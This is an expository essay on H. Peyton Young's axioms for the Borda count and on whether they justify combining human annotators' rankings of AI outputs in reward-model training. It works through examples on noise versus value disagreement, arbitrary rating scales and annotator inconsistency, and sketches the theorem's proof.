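# Young's axioms for the Borda count, and whether they justify it for combining annotators' rankings of AI outputs

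## Combining annotators' rankings into one score

The Borda count is a voting rule that combines several people's rankings of the same options into one ranking. In each person's ranking, an option earns one point for every option below it, and the option with the most points in total comes first. Jean-Charles de Borda argued for the rule in the eighteenth century against the Marquis de Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes their dispute as still unsettled. In 1974 H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for combining rankings that satisfies four particular conditions, or axioms. Voting theorists still use his result as a benchmark. Goto and Nakada (2026), for instance, present their axioms for two related rules as closely comparable to Young's.

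The theorem has since become relevant to artificial intelligence. Companies that build language models ask people to compare or rank the models' outputs, then train the models on the answers. People often disagree about which output is better, but training produces one score for each output, so it combines conflicting rankings, as a voting rule does.

### From rankings to scores

An annotator is a person who judges outputs for a developer. The annotator sees a prompt, such as a user's question, and several outputs, each an AI model's response to that prompt. Depending on the task, the annotator either picks the best output or ranks them all. A full ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, because the first output beats K−1 others, the second beats K−2, and so on. For example, ranking four outputs gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives thirty-six.

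For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, mainly so that the team could collect comparisons faster. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore kept each prompt's comparisons together and divided the loss by the number of comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a second reason for the division, which is that prompts with more outputs would otherwise weigh more because they generate more pairs. A prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

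Annotators now usually see fewer outputs. They typically choose the better of two, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual maximum at four. In that paper's dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, annotators pick one favourite out of four. This settles only three of the six pairs and leaves the order of the other three outputs unknown. Some projects still collect full rankings. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), over 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four outputs per prompt.

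The developer uses such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance an annotator prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that the annotator prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the reward model scores the annotator's choice well above the alternative and large when it scores the choice well below. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that earn higher scores, usually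 with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The score does not record which annotators preferred which output. Suppose five annotators compare A with B, and three prefer A. The loss is lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 3/5, which gives A a lead of about 0.41. The two dissenters reduce A's lead, which would have been much larger if all five had preferred A. But the reward model would give A the same lead whether the dissenters had misread the outputs or had a considered objection to A.

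### Voting terms and a five-annotator example

A profile is the collection of all annotators' rankings of the same outputs. In many preference datasets, each profile contains only one person's ranking. Zhang and colleagues list two earlier open datasets, HH and PRISM, in which a single annotator judged each prompt, whereas 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment have at least ten annotators. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) draws a dataset with larger profiles from OpenAI's survey, in which an average of 16.7 people per prompt ranked four outputs and then judged what a good output should contain. When each prompt has one annotator, only the reward model combines conflicting preferences, as it generalises from one person's judgement on one prompt to another person's on a similar prompt.

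*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. An annotator, however, sees only a few of the endless possible outputs, and the developer wants scores for outputs that nobody has judged. Young's theorem applies most directly to the simplest case, a single prompt with a fixed set of outputs that every annotator ranks in full, and the definitions that follow assume this case.

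The margin of one output over another is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each rank and adds up each output's points over the annotators. Plurality, for example, gives one point for first place and none for any other rank. With K outputs, the Borda count gives K−1 points for first place, K−2 for second, and so on down to zero, so each annotator gives an output one point for every output ranked below it.

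A majority winner is an output that more than half of the annotators rank first. A Condorcet winner is an output that beats every other output in head-to-head majority comparison. Every majority winner is also a Condorcet winner, because the annotators who rank it first form a majority in each comparison. A Condorcet winner may not be a majority winner, as in a five-voter example from *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) where one voter ranks it first and the other four rank it second. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

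Suppose three of five annotators rank output A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A first place is worth two points and a second place one.

| Output | Points from the three annotators | Points from the two annotators | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins, although three of the five annotators rank A first. That majority also makes A the Condorcet winner, because A beats both B and C by three to two.

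Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, defines an output's Borda score both by rank points and by the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, and the two always agree. Here A wins three comparisons against B and three against C, for a score of six. B wins only two against A but all five against C, for a score of seven. A leads each rival by 1, while B trails A by 1 and leads C by 5. So B wins because it beats C by so much, even though no annotator ranks C first. A is still the Condorcet winner, because that requires only beating each rival by some margin, whereas the Borda count adds up the margins.

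The result also depends on how many points a second place earns. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place t points, and a last place 0. A then scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3t, so B wins when t exceeds one third. A therefore wins under plurality, where t is 0, and B wins under the Borda count, where t is one half on this scale. The five rankings don't determine which value of t is correct, so anyone defending the Borda count has to explain why the steps between ranks should be equal.

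Similar results occur with other numbers of voters and options. In another of Procaccia and Singh's profiles, two of the three voters rank the same option first out of four, but it loses the Borda count by six points to seven. Procaccia and Singh also construct a profile with 100 voters and five options in which plurality, the Borda count and head-to-head majorities pick three different winners.

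Some AI laboratories also use the Borda count, but describe it as ranking by average position. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank three outputs per prompt, and built one crowd ranking by averaging each output's position. When every ranking is complete, an output's average points equal the number of outputs minus its average position, so ordering outputs by average position, lowest first, gives the same result as ordering them by Borda score. In the five-annotator example, the average positions are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so B again comes first.

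Halpern and colleagues explain that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each output that can be set independently, the usual loss for training a reward model ranks outputs by their Borda scores. Young's 1974 theorem is therefore relevant to reward models, even though most developers who train them do not explicitly choose the Borda count.

### Noise or a difference of values

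The reason annotators disagree affects both how much the choice between A and B matters and what kind of argument could settle it. If there is a right answer and each annotator reports it with some error, a good rule recovers that answer as often as possible. But the annotators may instead want different things from an AI system and report their wishes accurately. In that case there is no right answer to recover, and a good rule treats the competing wishes fairly.

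An agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they make errors or because they have different preferences. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that all comparisons are alike. If each annotator independently gave the right answer about 84% of the time, two annotators would agree on roughly 73% of comparisons. The rate would be the same if nobody made errors but 84% of annotators sincerely preferred one output and 16% the other. In the first case, a majority of five annotators would be right about 97% of the time, and a larger group would do better still. In the second, more annotators would only give a more precise estimate of the minority's size. Asking the same people again would be more informative, since settled values should mostly stay the same between sittings while random errors change.

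There is evidence that annotators' disagreement reflects both noise and differing values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early study from 2019, reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. That looks like noise, at least in large part. For differing values, there is a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Each person chose among four outputs per prompt, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. In one of their illustrations, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith while others would prefer a secular one.

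The survey shows that differences in values appear when the outputs vary enough to reveal them. It does not show how much of the disagreement in ordinary training data comes from such differences, and the outputs there may vary too little to reveal them. When Zhang and colleagues drew four outputs from a model in the standard way, in 60–80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put physical and economic security first. OpenAI likewise chose prompts on which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, and concluded that some disagreements reflect "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone". It would be too strong to read every split panel as a conflict of values, but on prompts like these the view that disagreement is noise looks hard to defend.

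The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes procedural defences of a voting rule, which are based on features of the rule itself, from epistemic ones, which are based on how often the rule finds the correct answer. Young's theorem is a procedural defence, because it derives the Borda count from axioms. In other work, Young also gave an epistemic defence, showing that under a suitable model of voters' errors the Borda count picks the option most likely to be best. That defence depends on how good the model of errors is, and it does not apply where the annotators have made no errors.

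Suppose the five annotators rank the outputs sincerely. Choosing A gives three of them their first choice and two their last. Choosing B gives two their first choice and three their second. The three can object that they are a majority and agree that A is best, yet the Borda count chooses B. Young's theorem suggests the reply that anyone who accepts his four axioms for combining rankings must accept the Borda count, and therefore B. The strength of this reply depends on whether the axioms give the three annotators, or the developer who trains on their rankings, a reason to accept B.

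## What follows if each annotator's rating scale is arbitrary

Young's axioms apply to rules that take rankings as input, so they cannot justify the choice to use rankings. A developer could instead ask annotators to rate every output from 0 to 100, then average the ratings. The ratings might show that an annotator finds A slightly better than B and far better than C, while a ranking would show only the order. The usual reason for giving up this information is that the same rating may mean different things to different annotators.

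Annotators use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for reward-model training, describes annotators who compress a 0–100 scale, stretch it, or start from a different baseline. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) each gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Their correlations with the group's consensus ranking ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairwise comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

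### What an arbitrary scale means

An annotator's rating scale is arbitrary, in the strict sense, if applying any strictly increasing function to the ratings leaves their information unchanged. The function may differ between annotators, so if u_i(x) is annotator i's rating of output x, then u_i and φ_i(u_i) carry the same information for every strictly increasing function φ_i. For example, ratings of 9, 8 and 1 for A, B and C are equivalent to 3, 2 and 1, and also to 100, 2 and 1. The ratings therefore show only that the annotator ranks A over B over C.

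The economist Kenneth Arrow built this assumption into his theory of collective choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it is plausible for voting, where rankings are often all that anyone can obtain, but less so for a planner judging people's welfare. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow weaker assumptions. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) states several of them as axioms, each listing the transformations that must not affect the collective ranking.

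| Assumption | Changes that leave the information the same | What remains meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary scale | u_i becomes φ_i(u_i), for any increasing φ_i | Each annotator's ranking |
| Unknown zero and unit | u_i becomes a_i + b_i·u_i, with b_i > 0 | Relative sizes of gaps within one annotator's ratings |
| Common unit | u_i becomes a_i + b·u_i, with b > 0 | Sizes of gaps across annotators |
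| Common scale | u_i becomes a + b·u_i, with b > 0 | Gaps and levels across annotators |

If only the zero and unit of each annotator's scale are unknown, the scales differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The developer can then standardise each annotator's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *PEBS* makes this kind of assumption, since it estimates a shift and a stretch for each annotator.

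If annotators share a rating scale, the developer can average their raw ratings. If every annotator rates every output, they need only share a unit, because an annotator who adds ten points to every rating raises all the outputs' averages equally. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that adding up utilities is the only method that needs no more than a common unit and meets three further conditions: it treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. But in many preference datasets, different annotators judge different outputs. A lenient annotator would then raise the averages of whichever outputs they happened to rate, so annotators would need to share a zero point as well as a unit.

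Money is one possible common unit. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected over 25,000 answers from five people about how much they would pay to improve one output into another. They wanted to measure how much each improvement mattered, because a comparison counts a corrected medical error and a nicer turn of phrase equally, as one win each. They then divided each person's answers by that person's standard deviation, which removes any overall difference in how much people care. This matters less for serving a single developer's preferences, which is their purpose, than it would for combining several people's preferences fairly.

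Suppose again that the ranking of two outputs may depend only on the ratings of those two. A shift and a stretch can turn ratings of 8 and 6 into any other two numbers in the same order, so the gap between them is meaningful only when compared with a third rating. As d'Aspremont and Gevers explain, ratings with an unknown zero and unit are then no more useful than rankings. Arrow's theorem applies to both, and the only rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Standardising avoids this result only because an annotator's mean and standard deviation depend on the other outputs, so the rating of C can affect the order of A and B. The Borda count avoids it in a similar way.

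Standardising can also fail in practice. John Langford, a programme chair of a major machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*). Wang and Shah point out that reviewers often score too few items for anyone to estimate their scales, and that real distortions are more complicated than a shift and a stretch.

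### How a stretched scale changes the winner

Suppose the annotators in the five-annotator example give these ratings out of ten.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three annotators | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth annotator | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fifth annotator | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **Average** | **6.4** | **6.0** | **3.8** |
| Fifth annotator, on a stretched scale | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| **New average** | **6.0** | **6.4** | **3.8** |

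A has the highest average at first. The fifth annotator then triples every rating's distance from 5, and B overtakes A, although all five rankings stay the same. If the scale is arbitrary, the two sets of ratings carry the same information, so one of the winners must be an accident of how the fifth annotator uses numbers. Averaging also gives annotators more influence when they exaggerate.

Standardising solves this problem. B's average standardised rating is 0.59 and A's is 0.19, both before and after the stretch. But standardising corrects only for shifts and stretches, and an arbitrary scale may also bend, changing the gaps between ratings by different proportions. Suppose the first three annotators' scales bend so that they rate B at 4 instead of 6, still between A and C. A then wins by 0.34 to 0.21. The Borda count gives B seven points and A six in all these cases.

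### Why this does not single out the Borda count

Every rule that uses only rankings passes the same test. Plurality chooses A however the annotators scale their ratings, because three of them still rank A first. A rule that follows the first annotator's ranking would also pass. If annotators' scales are arbitrary, a developer has a reason to use rankings, but still has to decide how to combine them.

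The Borda count combines the annotators' rankings by introducing its own scale. In the table, the first three annotators put A two points above B, and B three points above C. The Borda count replaces both gaps with one point. It also treats all the annotators' favourites as equally good and all their last choices as equally bad. Adding these points would be natural if they measured everyone's preferences on a common scale, but the annotators never supplied one.

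A similar way to measure welfare is to assign the same value to everyone's best option and the same value to everyone's worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that some people have expensive tastes. It is not obviously fair to treat a modest person eating cheap food as equally well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar. The Borda count similarly gives an annotator who barely cares which output wins as many points to distribute as one who cares a great deal.

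The Borda count is still consistent with arbitrary scales, since its result depends only on rankings. Young derives its equal steps in points between ranks from his axioms, while the economist Eric Maskin argues that the number of options a person places between two others is evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

### The Borda score as an average percentile

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how the Borda count treats the strength of people's preferences. It defines an output's Borda score as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen output from the same set. Ties and the output's comparison with itself count as half. This definition changes the scale of the usual Borda score but not the order of the outputs.

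For a single annotator, that chance is the output's percentile among all the outputs, according to that annotator. Averaging over annotators gives

BC(a) = average over annotators i of F_i(u_i(a)),

where F_i(t) is the share of outputs that annotator i rates below t, plus half the share at exactly t. In the five-annotator example, A is at the 83rd percentile for three annotators and the 17th for two, so its average is about 57%. B averages 63% and C 30%.

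Without F_i, the formula would give the average utility, so F_i accounts for the whole difference between the two methods. It usually compresses extremes. If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, an output that moves from the mean to one standard deviation above it rises 34 percentile points. An output that moves from two standard deviations above the mean to three rises only about two points, although its utility increases by the same amount. If the utilities are evenly spaced, F_i is a straight line and there is no compression.

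Compression is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the Borda count and average utility rank outputs in the same order if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Random errors might behave this way, but differences in annotators' values often will not.

Their main example is a company whose AI assistant helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while the other 20% need the information to see how they could afford college. If including the information lowers each high-income student's utility by one unit and raises each low-income student's by ten, average utility rises by 1.2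 units. But users prefer the other content in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the Pell Grant information lower than the other content. Asking what users would pay might not solve the problem, since low-income students have less to spend.

With only two outputs to compare, plurality would leave out the grant just as the Borda count does, because rankings do not record that the minority's need is greater. In another of the paper's examples, the problem does come from the Borda count's equal steps between ranks. In a version with ten annotators, six give outputs A, B and C utilities of 10, 3 and 2, three give them 0, 3 and 2, and one gives them 0, 1 and 2. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B, and six annotators rank it first, but the Borda count chooses B by thirteen points to twelve. It counts the majority's seven-unit preference for A over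 B as one point, the same as their one-unit preference for B over C.

These examples are objections only if people's utilities are comparable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone gives A a utility of 0. In one case, half the annotators give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, so B is better on average. In another, the utilities are 1 and −3, so B is worse on average. The comparisons are evenly split in both cases. Someone who thinks each annotator's scale is arbitrary will reply that the two cases do not really differ, and that a method does not fail by treating them alike.

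That reply is hard to accept for the Pell Grant, where most people would say one group has much more at stake. It is easier to accept when annotators disagree about tone, because a rating of 95 might reflect a strong preference or just a habit of giving high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Whether ratings can help even on arbitrary scales

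Wang and Shah prove that ratings can add information to rankings even if scales are arbitrary, when there is a right answer to find. In their model, each item has one true value, and each reviewer reports an increasing function of that value. The functions can differ between reviewers in any way, and an adversary may choose them.

In the simplest version, two reviewers each score one item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Always choosing the item with the higher score may be no better, since one reviewer may give higher scores to everything. Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w(d))/2, where d is the gap between the scores and w is an increasing function such as d/(1 + d). The choice is close to a coin toss when the gap is small, but usually favors the higher-scoring item when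 the gap is large.

For example, suppose two items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and one reviewer reports true values while the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the method is right 80% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the method is right a third of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, it is right about 57% of the time. The average is above 50% for any pair of increasing scales, because if one assignment gives the worse item the higher score, the other always gives the better item the higher score by a larger margin.

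Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items, where each reviewer scores one randomly assigned pair. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method recovers the whole order more often than any method that uses only the rankings, whatever scales the reviewers use. So an arbitrary scale is not always a good reason to discard ratings. Stretching a reviewer's scale can still change the method's answer, because the answer depends on the size of the gap between the reviewer's two scores.

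The result depends, however, on assigning items at random, and Wang and Shah prove that in the two-item version no deterministic method is guaranteed to beat guessing. The advantage may also be small. In one of their simulations, their method made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, whereas trusting the higher score would always be right when reviewers' scales are accurate.

More importantly for annotators, the method recovers an order that is the same for everyone. Wang and Shah leave subjective disagreement as an open problem. If the five annotators care about different things, A has no true value for their ratings to distort. If they reported a single true order without error, their complete rankings would already reveal it. The result is most useful when each annotator sees only a few outputs and the question has a right answer, such as which output contains fewer factual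 errors.

### Whether the answers are settled preferences

All of these assumptions require each annotator to have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference only when asked. People also sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher, so the ranking a developer infers from an annotator's ratings may differ from the one the annotator would have given directly.

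In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs, or about 20%. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team also examined 44 inconsistent pairs whose exchanges were identical, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. Because these pairs were selected for their inconsistency, that proportion can't be used to estimate how often annotators have no real preference overall.

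In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which suggests that their inconsistency does not cancel out. But how people use the scale may explain part of that gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

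The evidence is fairly narrow. The study of wording used only seven pairs of requests, three of which the team judged equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators' preferences are probably stable in many comparisons where one output is clearly better, and they have not shown that removing inconsistent annotators improves the reward model. Their results give more reason for caution about value-laden questions than about preference data in general.

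Rankings would remove some of this inconsistency. If an annotator's whole scale moves between sittings, the ratings will change but the rankings within each sitting may not. Rankings would not help when the order itself is unreliable. In four of the PluriHarms pairs, one request was clearly more harmful than the other, yet in 31 of 392 cases an annotator rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a more graphic version.

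The Borda count gives such a ranking as much weight as a carefully considered one. In the five-annotator example, B beats A by one point. If the fifth annotator had no real preference between A and C, and happened to rank A second instead of last, A and B would tie at seven points each.

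## Young's theorem and how it is proved

Young's theorem is about rules that take a profile of strict rankings and return a set of winners. Each annotator ranks all K outputs without ties. The same rule must handle any number of annotators. It must return at least one winner and may return several joint winners.

Let X be the set of outputs, f(P) the set of winners that the rule f picks from profile P, and P + Q the profile formed by pooling two groups with no annotator in common. The four axioms are then:

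- Neutrality: f(σP) = σ(f(P)) for every relabelling σ of the outputs.
- Consistency: if f(P) and f(Q) have at least one output in common, then f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).
- Faithfulness: if P contains a single annotator, who ranks x first, then f(P) = {x}.
- Cancellation: if every output's margin over every other output in P is zero, then f(P) = X.

Young's theorem, as Merlin (2003) states it in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, is that for any fixed number of outputs, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Merlin adds that Young did not have to assume anonymity, the condition that which annotator gave which ranking makes no difference.

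The Borda count satisfies all four axioms. The points do not depend on the outputs' names, and a single annotator gives the most points to their first choice. Scores add up across groups, so if an output has the highest score in both groups, it also has the highest score in the pool, and any output that scores lower than it in either group scores lower in the pool. Cancellation holds because an output's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. If n annotators are evenly split on every pair, each output wins n/2 comparisons against each of its K−1 rivals, so all the scores are equal. It is harder to prove that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

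### What happens without each axiom

Young did not discuss whether all four axioms are necessary. 長久 (Nagahisa, 2022), in *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, a reconstruction of Young's proof, shows that they are, by giving for each axiom a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. The table does the same with rules that are mostly more familiar, and adds their results in the five-annotator example. (It assumes three outputs.)

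| Rule | The one axiom it breaks | Winner in the five-annotator example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Cancellation | A |
| Copeland's rule | Consistency | A |
| Every output always wins | Faithfulness | A, B and C |
| Borda count with extra weight for A | Neutrality | A |

Plurality breaks cancellation when, for example, two annotators have opposite rankings, ABC and CBA (where ABC means A over B over C). Every pair is tied, so under cancellation all three outputs should win, but plurality leaves out B because nobody ranks it first.

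Copeland's rule scores each output by the number of rivals it beats in head-to-head majority comparisons minus the number that beat it, and the highest score wins. In the five-annotator example, A beats both rivals and wins. A second group of three annotators ranks the outputs BAC, ACB and CBA. This group produces a majority cycle, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two to one, so all three outputs tie. Since A wins alone in the first group and ties for the win in the second, consistency requires A to win alone when the groups are pooled. But B's lead of 1 over A in the second group cancels A's lead of 1 over B in the first, and A and B tie under Copeland's rule.

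A rule that ignores the rankings and always declares every output a winner satisfies neutrality, consistency and cancellation. So does a reversed Borda count, which picks the output with the lowest score. Faithfulness excludes both rules.

The last rule in the table starts from each output's net score, which is the sum of its margins over its rivals. The net score equals twice the Borda score minus n(K−1), so it puts the outputs in the same order. In the five-annotator example, A's net score is 1 + 1 = 2, B's is −1 + 5 = 4, and C's is −1 − 5 = −6. Tripling A's net score because it is A's makes A win by six to four. The rule is still consistent, because weighted scores also add up, and it satisfies cancellation, because when every margin is zero, A's tripled score is zero too. It is also faithful with three outputs, because a single annotator gives them net scores of 2, 0 and −2, and no positive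 weights can change that order.

The three annotators who rank A first can reject any one of the axioms and find a rule that satisfies the other three and under which A wins or ties.

Nagahisa proves that neutrality is unnecessary when there are only two outputs. We can pair off annotators who disagree until all those left prefer the same output. Both outputs win among the paired annotators by cancellation, the preferred output wins for each remaining annotator by faithfulness, and it therefore wins overall by consistency. Neutrality is needed when there are three or more outputs, which is also when majority preferences can form cycles.

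### From scoring rules to equal steps

The shortest way to derive the Borda count starts from a more general result, that neutrality, anonymity and consistency lead to scoring rules. J. H. Smith showed this in 1973 for rules that return a ranking, and Young showed it in 1975 for rules that return a set of winners. Cancellation then determines how many points each rank gets.

Merlin presents a version of the proof for rules that return a ranking. It compares two outputs at a time. For each rank, it takes the number of annotators who place A there and subtracts the number who place B there. In the five-annotator example, A has three first places, no second places and two last places, while B has two, three and none, so the differences are 1, −3 and 2. If all the differences were zero, A and B would have to tie, so the comparison between them depends only on this list of differences.

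Consistency requires that if A comes out ahead in each of two groups, it also comes out ahead in the pool. The lists that favour A therefore form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them also favours A. By neutrality, the lists that favour B are the mirror image of this set. A flat boundary can separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and the coefficients in its equation, one for each rank, are the points. With points of 1, t and 0, A's lead over B in the example is 1 − 3t, which again is positive only when t is below one third.

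The argument does not determine the result on the boundary, where A and B have equal points. A rule might break such ties with another set of points, for example by counting first places, then second places among the outputs tied for the most. Smith and Young add a continuity axiom to exclude these composite rules. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, calls it the overwhelming-majority axiom. It requires that when enough copies of one group join another group, every overall winner is also a winner in the copied group.

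The composite rule just described violates this. If one annotator ranks ACB and another BAC, A and B have one first place each, and A wins on second places. A still wins with a million copies of this pair. But adding one annotator who ranks BCA gives B one more first place than A, so B wins, and one annotator has changed the result produced by the other two million.

Young's 1974 theorem does not need continuity as a separate assumption. Cancellation applies to a second set of points used to break ties as well as to the main set, and if both sets have equal steps between ranks, outputs that tie on the first also tie on the second.

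For three outputs, we can again use points of 1, t and 0, because faithfulness makes a first place worth more than any other rank. When two annotators rank ABC and CBA, every pair is tied, so cancellation requires all three scores to be equal. A and C have 1 point each and B has 2t, so t must be one half. Neutrality, consistency and faithfulness alone allow any value of t below 1, so either A or B could win the example with five rankings. Cancellation fixes t at one half, which is above the threshold of one third, so B wins.

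Opposite rankings are not enough for four outputs. They force the first and last ranks together to earn as much as the two middle ranks together, but points of 5, 4, 1 and 0 also meet that condition. A profile of four annotators excludes them:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | D | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | A | D |

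Each of the six pairs is split two to two. For example, annotators 1 and 2 prefer A to B while 3 and 4 prefer B to A, and annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to C while 2 and 4 prefer C to A. If the four ranks earn s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ points, the totals are:

- A: s₁ + 3s₃
- B: 3s₂ + s₄
- C: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄
- D: 2s₁ + 2s₄

Cancellation requires all four totals to be equal. Setting A's total equal to C's gives 2s₃ = s₂ + s₄, so the gap between the scores for second and third place equals the gap between third and last. Setting B's total equal to C's gives 2s₂ = s₁ + s₃, so the gap between first and second is the same size. With the Borda count's scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, every output gets six points. With scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0, B would win with twelve points, against eight for A and ten each for C and D, although no output beats any other.

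This profile comes from a construction that works for any number of outputs. It starts with two pairs of opposite rankings, ABCD with DCBA and DBAC with CABD. Swapping the last two outputs in DCBA moves A above B, and swapping the middle two in CABD moves B above A. Together, the swaps leave every pair of outputs tied. But A gains the difference in points between third and last place and loses the difference between second and third, so cancellation requires the two differences to be equal. With more outputs, the swaps can be made at any two pairs of adjacent places, so the difference in points must be the same between all adjacent places.

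Young's selection of the Borda count therefore depends heavily on cancellation, and replacing that axiom can lead to a different rule. Merlin reports Lepelley's 1992 theorem that plurality is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, anonymity, consistency and continuity and under which a majority winner always wins. The Borda count can also be singled out without cancellation. Smith, and later Fishburn and Gehrlein, proved that it is the only non-composite scoring rule that never picks an output that loses every head-to-head comparison.

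Myerson proves the general result about scoring rules for any finite set of permitted answers, not just rankings, using neutrality, consistency and the overwhelming-majority axiom. If annotators may only pick a favourite, as in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, a neutral scoring rule must give the same score to every output an annotator did not pick. The rule is therefore plurality if it rewards being picked at all. Cancellation cannot be used here, because the answers do not show how annotators compare the outputs they did not pick, and so do not show whether those pairs are tied.

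### From margins to Borda scores

Young published his theorem on the Borda count in 1974, a year before his general result. His proof uses margins instead of points. It first shows that a rule satisfying consistency and cancellation can depend only on the margins.

Suppose two groups, P and Q, have the same margins and no annotator in common. Let R be a third group whose rankings are those of P turned upside down. Every pair is tied in P + R, and also in Q + R, so by cancellation every output wins in both. Now pool all three groups. If we think of the pool as P joined by Q + R, consistency makes its winners the same as those of P. If we think of it as Q joined by P + R, its winners are those of Q. The two groups must therefore have the same winners. (If P and Q do share annotators, one can compare each of them with a separate group that has the same margins.)

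This is why Young did not need to assume anonymity. When two annotators exchange rankings, the margins stay the same, so the winners must too. In *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, Brandl and Peters (2018) adapt Young's method to rules that sort options into an approved and a disapproved class. They note that this first step works whatever kind of result the rule returns.

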